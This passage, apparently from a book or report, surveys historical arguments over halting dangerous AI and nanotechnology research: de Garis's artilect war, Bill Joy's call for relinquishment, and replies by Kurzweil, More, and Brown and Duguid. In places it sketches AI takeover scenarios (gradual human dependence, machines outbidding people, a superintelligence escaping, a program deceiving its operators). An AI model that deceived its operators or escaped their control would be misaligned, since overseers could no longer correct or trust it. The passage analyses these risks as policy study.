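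The chip maker example doesn't explain why a government couldn't make all domestic firms stop. A powerful industry can use its political influence to prevent this. In de Garis's account, the industry takes decades to build up that power, so a ban would meet less resistance the earlier it came.

He considered the military pressure even stronger. He expected the United States and China to be bitter rivals for decades, and neither defense ministry could let the other build the more intelligent robot soldier. Public opposition might slow or even stop commercial work, but governments would respond by making military research more secret. If alarmed researchers resigned, Cosmists would make up a higher proportion of those who stayed, and the laboratories might start screening applicants for Cosmist opinions.

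But de Garis's other forecasts weaken this argument. In a shorter paper for a 2008 conference, also called *The Artilect War*, he predicted that a global government would probably exist by the middle of the century and that the conflict over artilects would come late in the century. If both dates were right, the world state that in 1990 he had considered necessary for a ban would exist before the machines did. In his scenario, the Terrans seize this government in a coup and start killing Cosmists. He did not explain why the government could not first pass a law and send inspectors.

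### A mass movement, a war and a show of hands

De Garis claimed that the rise of artificial brains was unstoppable, with one exception. He found it hard to imagine what could stop it "unless some mass political movement is formed". The robot market might produce such a movement. Customers would keep buying because the robots steadily improved, but the same improvement would frighten them as the robots came closer to human intelligence. Some owners would start to ask how intelligent the next models would be, and whether anyone should set a limit.

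De Garis did not expect the movement to win peacefully. In his forecast, the debate escalates to sabotage and the assassination of company heads. The Terrans realize they must strike before artilects become too powerful to defeat, and the Cosmists, expecting this, arm themselves first. The resulting war kills billions.

He reached that number by extending a graph of deaths in major wars: about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and between 50 and 100 million in the Second. The graph is a poor guide to the next war, because no war since 1945 has killed as many people as the Second World War, even though weapons have become far more destructive.

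At the end of his lectures, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, despite the risk that they might decide to wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the vote usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. These informal polls are weak evidence of what the general public thought, because the voters had chosen to attend a talk on godlike machines and had just heard a Cosmist speak.

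If the votes meant anything, they suggested that a halt faced an obstacle other than economics, because some people wanted the machines built even at the risk of extinction. Verification can help parties who would all prefer to stop, but it can't settle a disagreement with people who don't. De Garis, who didn't, wrote in 2001 that never building artilects would be a greater tragedy than the end of the human species.

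### The trillion-dollar forecast

De Garis's claim that economic pressure would be irresistible depended on forecasts of how large the industry would become. In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, the summary of a 1997 seminar, he predicted that brain-like computers would be a trillion-dollar industry in 20 years. He also hoped for such an industry, which his website called part of his "dream in life", as quoted in *Robokitty and Artificial brain building*, a news story that reached a mailing list in 2000.

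The industry was nowhere near that size in 2017. The market research firm IDC expected worldwide spending on AI systems that year to be about $12.5 billion, roughly one eightieth of his figure. He was more accurate about the industry's growth than about its timing. By 2026 investors valued a single AI company at more than a trillion dollars, although a company's value is not the same as an industry's yearly sales. He was also right that people would want computers they could talk to, and that the United States and China would become rivals in AI.

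A later forecast was much less accurate. In February 2001, de Garis predicted in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* that the world would spend hundreds of trillions of dollars a year on brain-based computing within 10 to 20 years. The world's entire economic output was only about $100 trillion in 2021.

De Garis's own project also fell behind. In 1997 he expected to have an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. In February 2001 his team, by then in Brussels, was starting on one with nearly 100 million, and he expected to reach a billion in about four more years. In 2008, at Xiamen University in China, he was beginning a four-year project to build a brain from 15,000 small neural networks, only 50% more than the 10,000 he had planned in 1997 for a robot kitten. The budget was 3 million yuan, a little over $400,000.

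So the economic momentum that de Garis described did not yet exist. A government that wanted to stop his work in 2001 would have faced a researcher willing to move, not a trillion-dollar industry. Between 1997 and 2008 he worked on artificial brains in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China, and his career is a small example of how a ban in one country can send the work to another.

### Whether "it will happen anyway" is an excuse

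Neither man relied mainly on inevitability to justify his own work. De Garis opens his manuscript by asking why he doesn't stop, and answers that the prospect of building godlike creatures fills him with religious awe. He adds that artificial brains would do useful work for 30 or 40 years before they became dangerous, so stopping now would be premature. In the meantime he would warn people, so they had a chance to stop the Cosmists if they wished.

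This plan conflicts with his economic argument. He wanted humanity to postpone the decision until artificial brains threatened to become much smarter than people. But he also predicted that by then the industry would be the largest in the world, with armies and millions of jobs depending on it, and almost impossible to stop. If he was right, the easiest time to stop was while he was writing, and advising people to wait made it less likely that they would ever have the choice he said he was trying to give them.

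Warwick had a better defense for some of his work. Implants that help paralyzed people are valuable whether or not machines take over, and if he was right about merging, they also reduce the danger. His learning robots are harder to defend this way. Salon's reporter noticed that he called it "crazy and stupid" to give machines power over how the world operates, then immediately described how he was making his robots more intelligent. He also had ordinary professional reasons to continue. He told Abram that when he took over the cybernetics department in 1988, it had about seven academics and too few students, and he had to bring in research money.

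Others have used inevitability as an excuse more directly, arguing that a researcher does no harm by helping to build machines that will come anyway. But one researcher's contribution can change when they come. Suppose 1,000 equally productive researchers would need 50 years to build an artilect that kills everyone. If one of them leaves and nobody takes the job, the others need about 18 days longer, which gives a world of six billion people 300 million additional years of life in total. The gain shrinks if the laboratory hires a replacement who is nearly as good, and it disappears if the replacement is just as good.

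This excuse is therefore stronger for researchers who are easier to replace. De Garis was in a weak position to use it. He described himself as the planet's pioneering brain builder and hoped people would remember him as the "father of the artificial brain". Someone who claims that much credit for a technology can't also claim that it would have arrived just as soon without him.

His remark about researchers who resign suggests a better reason to stay. If worried scientists leave a weapons laboratory and enthusiasts replace them, the laboratory may become more reckless. But staying helps only if the worried scientists would act differently from their replacements, such as by insisting on safeguards or warning the public. De Garis did warn the public, but he also thought that opponents inside a military laboratory could damage its work only temporarily, which leaves them little reason to stay.

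Researchers who believe a halt is impossible can also help make it so, as states can. Whitby held that researchers have ethical duties whatever they predict, and he wanted them to open their work to public scrutiny. A scientist who refuses to take part may achieve almost nothing alone, but a public refusal can show colleagues that they would not be the only ones to stop.

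## Bill Joy's call in 2000 to give up dangerous research

Bill Joy built computers and software that other people's research relied on. As a graduate student at Berkeley he led the design of a widely used version of the Unix operating system, and in 1982 he co-founded Sun Microsystems, which made powerful computers for businesses and laboratories. By 2000 he was Sun's chief scientist and had co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. In April 2000 he published a 24-page essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in Wired, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology. He asked scientists to give up some of their work, which neither Warwick nor de Garis had asked of their colleagues.

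### Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would merge with robots. Joy had always thought of conscious robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who based his forecast on the growth of computing power. Kurzweil expected a personal computer to match the processing power of the human brain by about 2020, according to *Manifest Technology* (Dixon, 2000), a newspaper profile of Joy. Joy came to believe that computers could keep improving at their usual pace for another 30 years. At that pace, they would double in power every 18 months and be a million times as powerful by 2030.

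Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most described how people could lose control without any machine seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for humans to make, and by then switching the machines off would be suicidal.

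Joy turned the page and learned that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and injured many others over 17 years. One had badly wounded Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane", as Markoff (2000) reported in The New York Times, but admitted he saw some merit in the reasoning.

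Warwick had made a similar point about dependence on the Internet. Kaczynski's version is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on competition. A hospital with no competitors would still hand over diagnosis to a machine that made fewer mistakes, and its patients would want it to. An agreement between rival firms or states would not stop this. Joy took his worries to the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which is how Kaczynski's passage describes people losing control.

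Joy also read Hans Moravec's book *Robot*, which describes a more directly economic way for people to disappear. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford them. Suppose a family can pay $1,000 a year for a field that grows its food, while a robot firm can earn $10,000 a year by covering the field with solar panels. The firm outbids the family without wishing it harm. Moravec thought governments could tax the robots' output to support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. But a country that taxed its robot industries heavily might lose them to one that didn't, so competition threatens this remedy as well as a halt.

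In a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, Joy asked only for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become. The text of the talk is *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). He later expanded the talk into the Wired essay, where he called for giving up research.

### Why Joy saw no alternative

The essay covers genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (including intelligent machines). Joy thought all three were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but if a machine copied itself once a day and every copy did the same, there would be more than a billion machines after 30 days.

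The new technologies would also be easier to build, because they would not need rare materials or large facilities. Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough once ordinary computers could design an organism or a molecular machine. A small group, or one deranged person, could then do damage that previously only a state could do.

Joy objected that Drexler's active shields could attack all life on Earth, which they were meant to protect, much as an immune system can attack its own body. He also doubted that anyone could build them in time. The "only realistic alternative" he saw was "relinquishment", his word for giving up research that is too dangerous.

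Joy's objection to shields is too broad if it covers every defense. Vaccines and antivirus programs are less dangerous than the things they protect against, and Joy later raised money to develop vaccines.

The rest of the argument applies better to germs than to robots. Germs already copy themselves, and a laboratory can grow them cheaply. A robot needs metal, motors and chips to copy itself, so knowledge alone is not enough. An AI program is easy to copy but still needs a computer that can run it. Joy's fear that individuals could build dangerous AI therefore depended on his forecast that everyone would own a vastly more powerful computer. The huge data centers that Katzke and Futerman describe suggest that individuals would still be far behind. A superintelligence could also take over without copying itself, so the takeovers that Kaczynski and Moravec imagined do not depend on self-replication.

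### What he asked for and what he left vague

Joy defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This is broader than a ban on products because it includes research that has not yet produced anything. But he did not list the kinds of knowledge, say who should choose them, or set a date for stopping. He wrote that people would understand what to relinquish if they could first agree, as a species, on what they wanted. Dixon found little practical advice in the essay beyond relinquishment.

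Some of the essay's vagueness was deliberate. In a later Wired interview, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), Joy said that the essay would have been less striking if it had proposed a set of solutions. He had published a short list of suggestions in The Washington Post soon after the essay, and wished more people had noticed it.

The least clear part of Joy's proposal is how much AI research he wanted to stop. If he meant only work on self-replicating robots, almost every AI researcher in 2000 could have agreed without changing their work, because nobody was close to making one. If he meant any work that might lead to machines as intelligent as people, he was asking much of the field to stop, although nobody knew which research would lead to such machines. He also believed that faster computers were bringing the danger closer, which implies that slowing his own industry would have been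 one of the most effective steps, but he did not ask for that. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, quotes him as saying that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous. He could imagine reaching that conclusion but had not yet done so.

### Joy's own version of the economic argument

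Joy stated the economic argument against his own proposal. He wrote that governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but that companies were doing almost all the development of the new technologies, driven by the financial incentives and competitive pressures of global capitalism. He told Markoff he doubted that anyone could rein in commercial development. In an interview that April, Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he listed seven ways in which the new technologies would be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, including their enormous commercial value. He expected scientists and businesses to resist interference, and governments to prefer doing nothing.

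"Almost exclusively" was an exaggeration. Governments had paid for the Human Genome Project and much AI research, and the US government was about to launch its large nanotechnology program. Governments could have stopped funding some of this work without inspecting any company. That would have been a much smaller step than Joy proposed, though it would not have affected privately funded research.

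Joy also described the kind of trap that the two-firm example illustrates. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that actions reasonable for each person can add up to an unacceptable result, as with pollution. He thought the new technologies were worse because a single actor could cause a global disaster.

If each racing firm has its own 5% chance of releasing something unstoppable, a second firm joining the first raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 9.75%. With the earlier payoffs, the second firm gains one point of profit but adds 4.75 points to its own expected loss, so it should stay out. But if 50 firms are already racing, disaster is about 92% likely, and another firm adds only about 0.4 points to its expected loss by joining. Joining becomes worthwhile once 32 others are racing. So even if every firm fully believes Joy's warning, the economic argument gets stronger as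 more firms become able to do the work.

Joy was inconsistent about who these actors were. He told Salon that he wasn't worried about companies, because supervising many of them was difficult but conceivable, whereas giving such power to every person was not. He told Walker that he worried less about a "megalomaniac" than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen and disastrous result. These fears call for different remedies, because keeping dangerous knowledge from individuals requires secrecy, while supervising companies requires them to open their laboratories to inspectors.

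### Testing his answers

Joy's main answer was verification. He proposed inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings. He admitted that the central difficulty was distinguishing forbidden work from legitimate work, since the new technologies did not divide clearly into commercial and military uses.

Suppose inspectors visit 10,000 laboratories, ten of which are secretly doing forbidden work. If they catch nine of the ten but wrongly suspect 5% of the others, they will also raise about 500 false alarms. Each false alarm could expose an innocent company's secrets and delay its products. Better inspectors would raise fewer false alarms, but only if forbidden work looked different from permitted work.

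In January 2001, Australian scientists announced that they had accidentally created a disease that killed laboratory mice while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for them (Scheinin 2001, *Guiding Science*). An inspector who visited beforehand would have found a genuine vaccine project.

Joy knew that companies would not want inspectors to see their secrets, so he suggested new forms of protection for intellectual property. He gave Salon the example of an unpublished patent, which would let a company study a virus and keep the exclusive right to a cure without telling strangers how the virus works. He saw a problem with enforcing a patent that nobody else could read, and said it sounded like Kafka. Such protection might make companies more willing to admit inspectors, but it would not help inspectors tell dangerous work from ordinary work. It would also keep outside scientists from noticing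 a danger that the company and the inspectors had missed.

He also wanted scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it, even if doing so harmed them personally. This answers the difficulty better, because insiders may know a project's purpose even when its equipment doesn't reveal it. Whistleblowing works much better against companies and other large organizations than against the small groups Joy feared. If each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a team of 50 has about a 64% chance of exposure that year, while a team of three has about a 6% chance. Whistleblowing also fails when insiders don't recognize the danger, as with the mouse vaccine.

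Joy cited as a precedent the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The treaty that followed in 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it, so the precedent is a poor model for verification, but it is better evidence about incentives. Joy explained that the weapons would have taken great effort to create but others could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer without them. The same reasoning could apply to AI if a rival can steal or copy a finished program. But biological weapons had no paying customers, and the United States kept its drug industry when it gave them up, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up research they expected to sell.

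### The reaction in the press and in Silicon Valley

The Washington Post reported on the essay on March 12, 2000, the day before the magazine went on sale. Joy told the Post reporter Joel Garreau that he wanted it to remind people of Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb. The comparison was awkward for someone who wanted research to stop, because Einstein had urged the United States to speed up its own uranium research. Over the following week Joy appeared on CNN, NPR, Good Morning America and several other broadcasts, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a brief magazine article.

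Much of the coverage was about Joy himself. Garreau quoted the Internet pioneer Stewart Brand, who called Joy "the adult in the room". Markoff contrasted him with the usual critics of technology, who came from outside the industry. But Markoff also quoted Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, who said that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens them.

*Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, an article on the British technology news site The Register, called the verification scheme impractical but approved of the idea of controls through intellectual property. It also doubted that a robotic world was possible in its readers' lifetimes, and suggested that a machine might never be more intelligent than its inventor. That suggestion should have seemed doubtful even in 2000, since Deep Blue already played chess far better than its designers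 did.

Joy found little support among his peers. Three weeks after publication, he said that the industry had shown no broad outpouring of concern and that ordinary people seemed more able to understand the point, according to Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*. Moravec told Chaudhry that people would turn into robots, which was "both inevitable and desirable". Joy complained of fatalism among scientists. He sent the essay to a few hundred senior people at Sun and got about 25 replies, all supportive, but those who disagreed may not have written back to their chief scientist.

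The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle told Chaudhry that relinquishment was impossible, and foolish because other countries might develop the technology. That is a reason for a country not to stop alone, but Joy had proposed inspections so that countries could stop together. Merkle also thought it premature to abandon the market, which had worked well so far. The market's record is weak evidence about a disaster that could happen only once, particularly when the technology is new.

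Brown and Duguid (2000), two researchers connected with the computer laboratory Xerox PARC, made a more useful criticism. They thought Joy saw a technological juggernaut clearly but saw none of the controls on it, because he paid too little attention to society. One of Joy's examples supports them. He cited the US Department of Agriculture's approval of about 50 genetically engineered crops to show how far the technology had already gone, but those approvals also show that companies needed a regulator's permission. Kurzweil and the philosopher Max More each replied that relinquishment could not work.

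### What Joy did afterward

Joy campaigned through 2000, giving at least one talk a week. In February 2001 he debated five experts at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco. There he said he might give up a search for new cancer treatments, even for a sick child, if the genetic research was too dangerous for everyone else. He also suggested limits on sharing dangerous knowledge. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, asked whether people should give up their understanding of the human genome because of a speculative theory.

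Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Joy a more personal challenge. "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory," she told him, adding that robotics could not advance without the fast computers he had made. Taken literally, this was an offer for both of them to stop, but Sun's rivals and other robotics laboratories would have carried on.

Joy had already given a similar reason for continuing his own work. He told Salon that the speed of personal computers was largely out of his hands, and that all he could do was send his essay to Andy Grove and Gordon Moore of Intel. At the time, he was trying to make software more reliable, which he thought helped defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only overwhelming force. But reliable software also makes it easier for people to hand control to machines, which was how the drift that Kaczynski's passage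 described began.

By the time he left Sun in September 2003, Joy had written two book manuscripts and published neither. The first was a warning, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The second contained recommendations, but he told Reiss they did not satisfy him. He stood by everything in the essay but no longer wanted government to take charge of controlling science. He wanted scientists to police themselves, with international organizations promoting ethical conduct. When Reiss asked what would make them accept this, he answered "Catastrophe." He said investors were still funding the technologies he feared because they would not have to pay for the damage.

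Joy later proposed making those who created the risks pay for them. He had already suggested at Grace Cathedral that companies include the risk of catastrophe in their accounts. By 2004 he wanted those doing research that their peers considered risky to buy insurance against catastrophes, according to the New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004). Two years later, in the TED talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy (2006) proposed that insurance replace regulation, which he thought probably wouldn't work. A company that wanted to sell a new drug would have to convince an actuary, instead of a regulator, that it was safe.

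Requiring insurance answers the economic argument more directly than inspections do, because it makes dangerous work less profitable. Suppose a project would earn $50 million but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a fair premium would be twice what the project earns, and the company would drop it. If the chance were one in 100,000, the premium would be $10 million and the company would go ahead. But actuaries estimate risks mainly from past losses, and there are none for a superintelligence. An insurer also couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction. Unless every country required the insurance, companies would also have a reason to move their riskiest projects to countries that didn't.

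Joy also supported one narrow restriction, and Kurzweil, who had rejected his broad proposal, agreed with him. In 2005 the US government published the genome of the influenza virus that killed 50 million people in 1918. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) argued in *A recipe for destruction*, an article in The New York Times, that publishing it was very dangerous.

By then Joy was an investor at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. In his 2006 talk he described a new $200 million fund for defenses against pandemics, including vaccines and rapid tests. He was also investing in companies that he expected to extend Moore's law, and he looked forward to giving everyone in the world a $10 or $100 computer for education. Six years earlier he had warned Salon that crazy people with such powerful computers could design new diseases. He had not withdrawn the warning, and he told the audience that more technology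 could not solve the problem he had described in Wired. But he said he didn't really talk about it anymore because it was too depressing.

Joy returned to dependence in a conversation with Hillis, published in Scientific American as *The Coming Entanglement* (2012). They agreed that nobody fully understood the Internet any longer, although people relied on it. Joy now doubted that a Hippocratic oath would help, because people have to keep managing such systems and can't predict what their actions will do. He and Hillis wanted to build a simpler network that would keep working if the Internet failed, but Joy said they first had to find a business case for it.

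## Why Ray Kurzweil and Max More said Joy's proposal could not work

Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the danger but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, a reply in the magazine Interactive Week that October, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the machines Joy feared were impossible. In his Wired essay, Joy had quoted Kurzweil, an optimist, as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

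The philosopher Max More had already rejected Joy's proposal in May, and more angrily, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More had helped found the institute, which promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging.

### Kurzweil's objections to a broad halt

Kurzweil thought the economic rewards ruled out a halt. He called the new technologies "roads paved with gold" and wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". But "economic suicide" describes a halt by one company or country while its competitors continue, and Joy had proposed a joint halt. Under a joint halt, everyone would still go without the new products, but nobody would fall behind a competitor.

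Joy was partly to blame for the misunderstanding. His "shining example" of relinquishment was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. A reader could reasonably conclude that he wanted some companies and countries to stop first.

Kurzweil also argued that there was no single thing to stop. He saw nanotechnology as the result of a long trend toward smaller components, which countless projects were advancing for different purposes. This counts against a joint halt, because an agreement has to specify what it forbids. But a rule can apply to a feature of a product instead of to a project, as one exhaust standard covers all cars wherever their drivers are going.

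He warned that abandoning a whole field would drive it underground, where work would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. This objection applies even if every government agrees to stop. But a secret laboratory can't recruit openly, sell its products or buy large machines without attracting attention. If profit is what draws people to this research, a ban that closes the market removes most of the attraction. Terrorists and secret military programs would remain, but they would have no commercial research to copy.

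The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, shared this worry. Its *Foresight Guidelines*, a set of safety rules for the field, argued that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. Those evaders might be very slow. If they had one ten-thousandth of the world's resources and progress was proportional to effort, they would need 200,000 years to do what the world could do in 20. If progress depended only on computing power, and theirs doubled every two years, they would be about 27 years behind, because computing power must double a little over 13 times to increase 10,000-fold. This shorter delay assumes that chipmakers keep improving their products during the ban.

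Kurzweil's moral objection was that a halt would let human suffering continue. He asked whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that scientists were cancelling new treatments because someone might misuse the technology. This objection applies even if every country stopped together, because patients would still lose those treatments. In 2000 it was a better reason to continue genetic engineering, which already supplied human insulin, than to pursue superintelligence, which had not yet helped anyone.

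Kurzweil also thought the good and bad uses of technology were too entangled to separate. He quoted an unnamed "observer", then revealed that it was Kaczynski, much as he had surprised Joy in his book. Kaczynski had written that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich industrial economy, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Kaczynski wanted to discard all of it, while Kurzweil thought the benefits justified continuing. But Kurzweil's own remedy was to discard some bad parts and keep the good ones. That is consistent with his claim about entanglement only if good and bad uses can be separated in particular designs, though not in whole fields.

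### Giving up only the dangerous designs

Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous designs within a field while continuing work on the rest. He took his examples from nanotechnology.

Drexler, Ralph Merkle and others had begun drafting the Foresight guidelines at a workshop in California in February 1999. One rule forbade machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. A designer could comply by making a machine depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped.

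The other example was Merkle's "broadcast architecture". In Drexler's original design, each assembler carried the complete plans for building another. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain how to remove the plans. One central computer sends instructions to many tiny assemblers, for example as pulses of pressure, and each assembler carries them out as they arrive without storing them. An assembler that escapes can do nothing by itself, and people can keep control of the central computer.

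These rules would have cost manufacturers very little. Freitas and Merkle point out that builders without plans are also smaller, simpler and quick to switch to a new product. Drexler later decided that manufacturers did not need self-replication. In *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, the Foresight Institute described self-replicating machines as needlessly inefficient compared with tiny tools assembled into a factory. Companies had no reason to want what these rules would forbid, so the economic argument has little force against them.

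A narrow rule can also deter cheats with a lower chance of catching them. Suppose a company could earn $100 million from a whole field but only $5 million from the dangerous designs, and the fine is $200 million. If the whole field is illegal, the fine deters the company only if it expects to be caught more than half the time. If only the dangerous designs are illegal, a chance of detection above 2.5% is enough. But cheating is harder to detect under a narrow rule, because inspectors have to examine what a laboratory is designing, whereas under a total ban any working laboratory is evidence of cheating.

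The Foresight guidelines, a narrower alternative to Joy's proposal, relied mainly on self-regulation. To address the problem of incentives, they called for denying those who refused to follow the rules access, where possible, to patents, technology and markets. In May 2000, two months after publishing his essay, Joy took part in a discussion of the draft and suggested that developers should have to buy insurance.

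Joy and Kurzweil's later protest against publishing the 1918 influenza genome was similarly fine-grained. They proposed that scientists publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, but share the full sequence only with researchers who gave suitable security assurances.

Kurzweil did not expect such limits to be enough. He also wanted regulators, computer-assisted police surveillance and technological "immune systems", and he cited computer viruses as evidence that immune systems work. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that the damage was less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He expected a much stronger response to anything that could kill on a large scale. But antivirus companies have often learned to stop a virus by studying computers it had already infected. People can learn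 this way from viruses that damage files, but they might not get the chance if a superintelligence escapes even once.

### What the equivalent for AI would have been

Kurzweil's reply contains no fine-grained rule for AI, although he expected robots to become more intelligent than people. The closest AI equivalent of the Foresight rule would forbid programs that copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission. Few legitimate companies would have objected to that in 2000. But it would not prevent the takeovers that Kaczynski and Moravec described, in which people willingly hand over control or machines outbid them.

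The broadcast architecture is harder to apply to AI. It is safe because the builders can't act without directions from a computer that people control, but with AI, that computer is itself the danger. A company can keep its program on its own machines and let customers use it only through a network. This makes the program harder for customers to copy or alter, but it doesn't stop the program from deceiving the company.

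A closer equivalent would be to give up machines that act, or redesign themselves, without a person's approval. Most useful software in 2000 could have met this condition. Unlike the nanotechnology rules, however, it takes away something buyers want, and they lose more as the machines improve. If a program does a job in ten minutes and a person takes five more to check it, the job takes 15 minutes, which many customers would accept. If a later version does the job in one minute, the same check makes it take six times as long. The economic argument therefore still applies to fine-grained relinquishment when the dangerous feature is also the one buyers want.

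In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Kurzweil declined to sign. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) called the criterion too vague and warned that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. He wanted to address the danger in a "more tailored way" but still did not describe a specific alternative.

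### More's claim that a halt was unworkable

More argued that a joint halt could not work because the world's six billion people "do not and will not agree" to give up technologies that offer massive benefits as well as military power. Forcing them to comply, he wrote, would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia".

But a treaty needs the consent only of the governments of countries where people can do the work, not of six billion people, and laws routinely bind citizens who would have voted against them. The fear of dystopia is a more serious objection, since a worldwide ban on work that anyone could do at home would require extremely intrusive surveillance, though a ban on work that only large organizations could do would require much less.

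More's main evidence was that nuclear weapons had spread, although they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. By 2000, 55 years after the first explosion, eight countries had them. Many others could have built them but did not. With a superintelligence nobody could control, such partial restraint would only delay the danger, because the first one built might be enough to cause a disaster.

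The nuclear case is also weaker evidence about a joint halt than More suggested, because the major powers never agreed to one. Joy's essay describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control that the United Nations did not adopt. Its failure is evidence that rivals find it hard to agree on a halt, but it doesn't show whether they would keep such an agreement.

Max More thought a partial halt would be worse than no halt, because it would disarm responsible people and leave powerful technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He accepted Kurzweil's fine-grained rules as a way to reduce accidents, but expected the least careful developers to ignore even those. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster so that they would have the best defenses.

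Hurrying makes some sense for new diseases, because researchers who understand a germ early can start work on a vaccine. For AI, it conflicts with More's own fears. He thought runaway AI was a far greater danger than genetic engineering and wanted more thought about how to limit it. A country that hurries may create runaway AI sooner and have less time to find those limits. Its rivals can also copy what it publishes, and its speed gives them another reason to hurry. Drexler had also wanted the democracies to stay ahead, but he wanted them to use their lead to proceed cautiously.

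More's answer, like Warwick's, was for people to merge with the machines. He thought that the faster people absorbed each advance into their organizations and bodies, the lower the risk would be.

### More's claim that a halt was unethical

Part of More's moral argument depends on his practical one. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might win them eternal life. Relinquishment would be an equally easy choice if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the risk of extinction. But More thought that it would require a great deal of sacrifice, that a worldwide halt had practically no chance of success, and that a partial halt would make disaster more likely. Someone who expects a joint halt to work can reject the last two points.

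More also raised objections that would apply even if a halt worked. He described aging and death as the "serial extinction of humanity", which new technology might end. He wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival.

The argument about aging is stronger the longer the halt lasts. Around 2000, roughly 50 million people died each year. If new technology could have prevented all of those deaths, a ten-year halt would have led to about 500 million deaths, or about 8% of the people then alive. Counting only those people, the halt would still have saved lives overall if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if the technology prevented only some deaths, or if future generations count too.

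Under a permanent halt, everyone alive would eventually die of something the technology might have cured. More's argument is therefore much stronger against relinquishment, which had no planned end, than against a pause. His preference for progress over survival is harder to apply to other people. He could accept a risk of death for himself, but an AI takeover would also kill or disempower billions of people who had not accepted that risk.

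### Brown and Duguid on the brakes Joy missed

Brown and Duguid doubted Joy's remedy but did not think the technologies were inevitable. In their first reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they called his neglect of society "tunnel vision".

*Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer reply, developed the point. As late as 1974, nuclear experts predicted that the United States would have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100. Technical problems, protests, regulation and the interests of gas and coal producers held the industry back. Genetically engineered food ran into similar opposition. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered corn, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars after the corn contaminated other crops.

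These cases challenge the economic argument's premise that more capable technology is profitable. Companies can stop without a treaty if public opposition or liability makes a product unprofitable. But opposition varied between countries. France got most of its electricity from nuclear power by 2000, and farmers in North and South America planted more engineered crops in the following years, although Brown and Duguid had quoted a supporter who declared food biotechnology "dead". Opposition also tends to be weaker when people like the product. Shoppers give up little by choosing ordinary corn, much less than they would by refusing software that saves them hours of work.

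Brown and Duguid thought it was too early to restrain work on intelligent robots. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the learning, language and common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a survey at a robotics conference in 2000, in which experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. Computers now learn from examples and converse fluently, so this part of the reply is no longer very reassuring.

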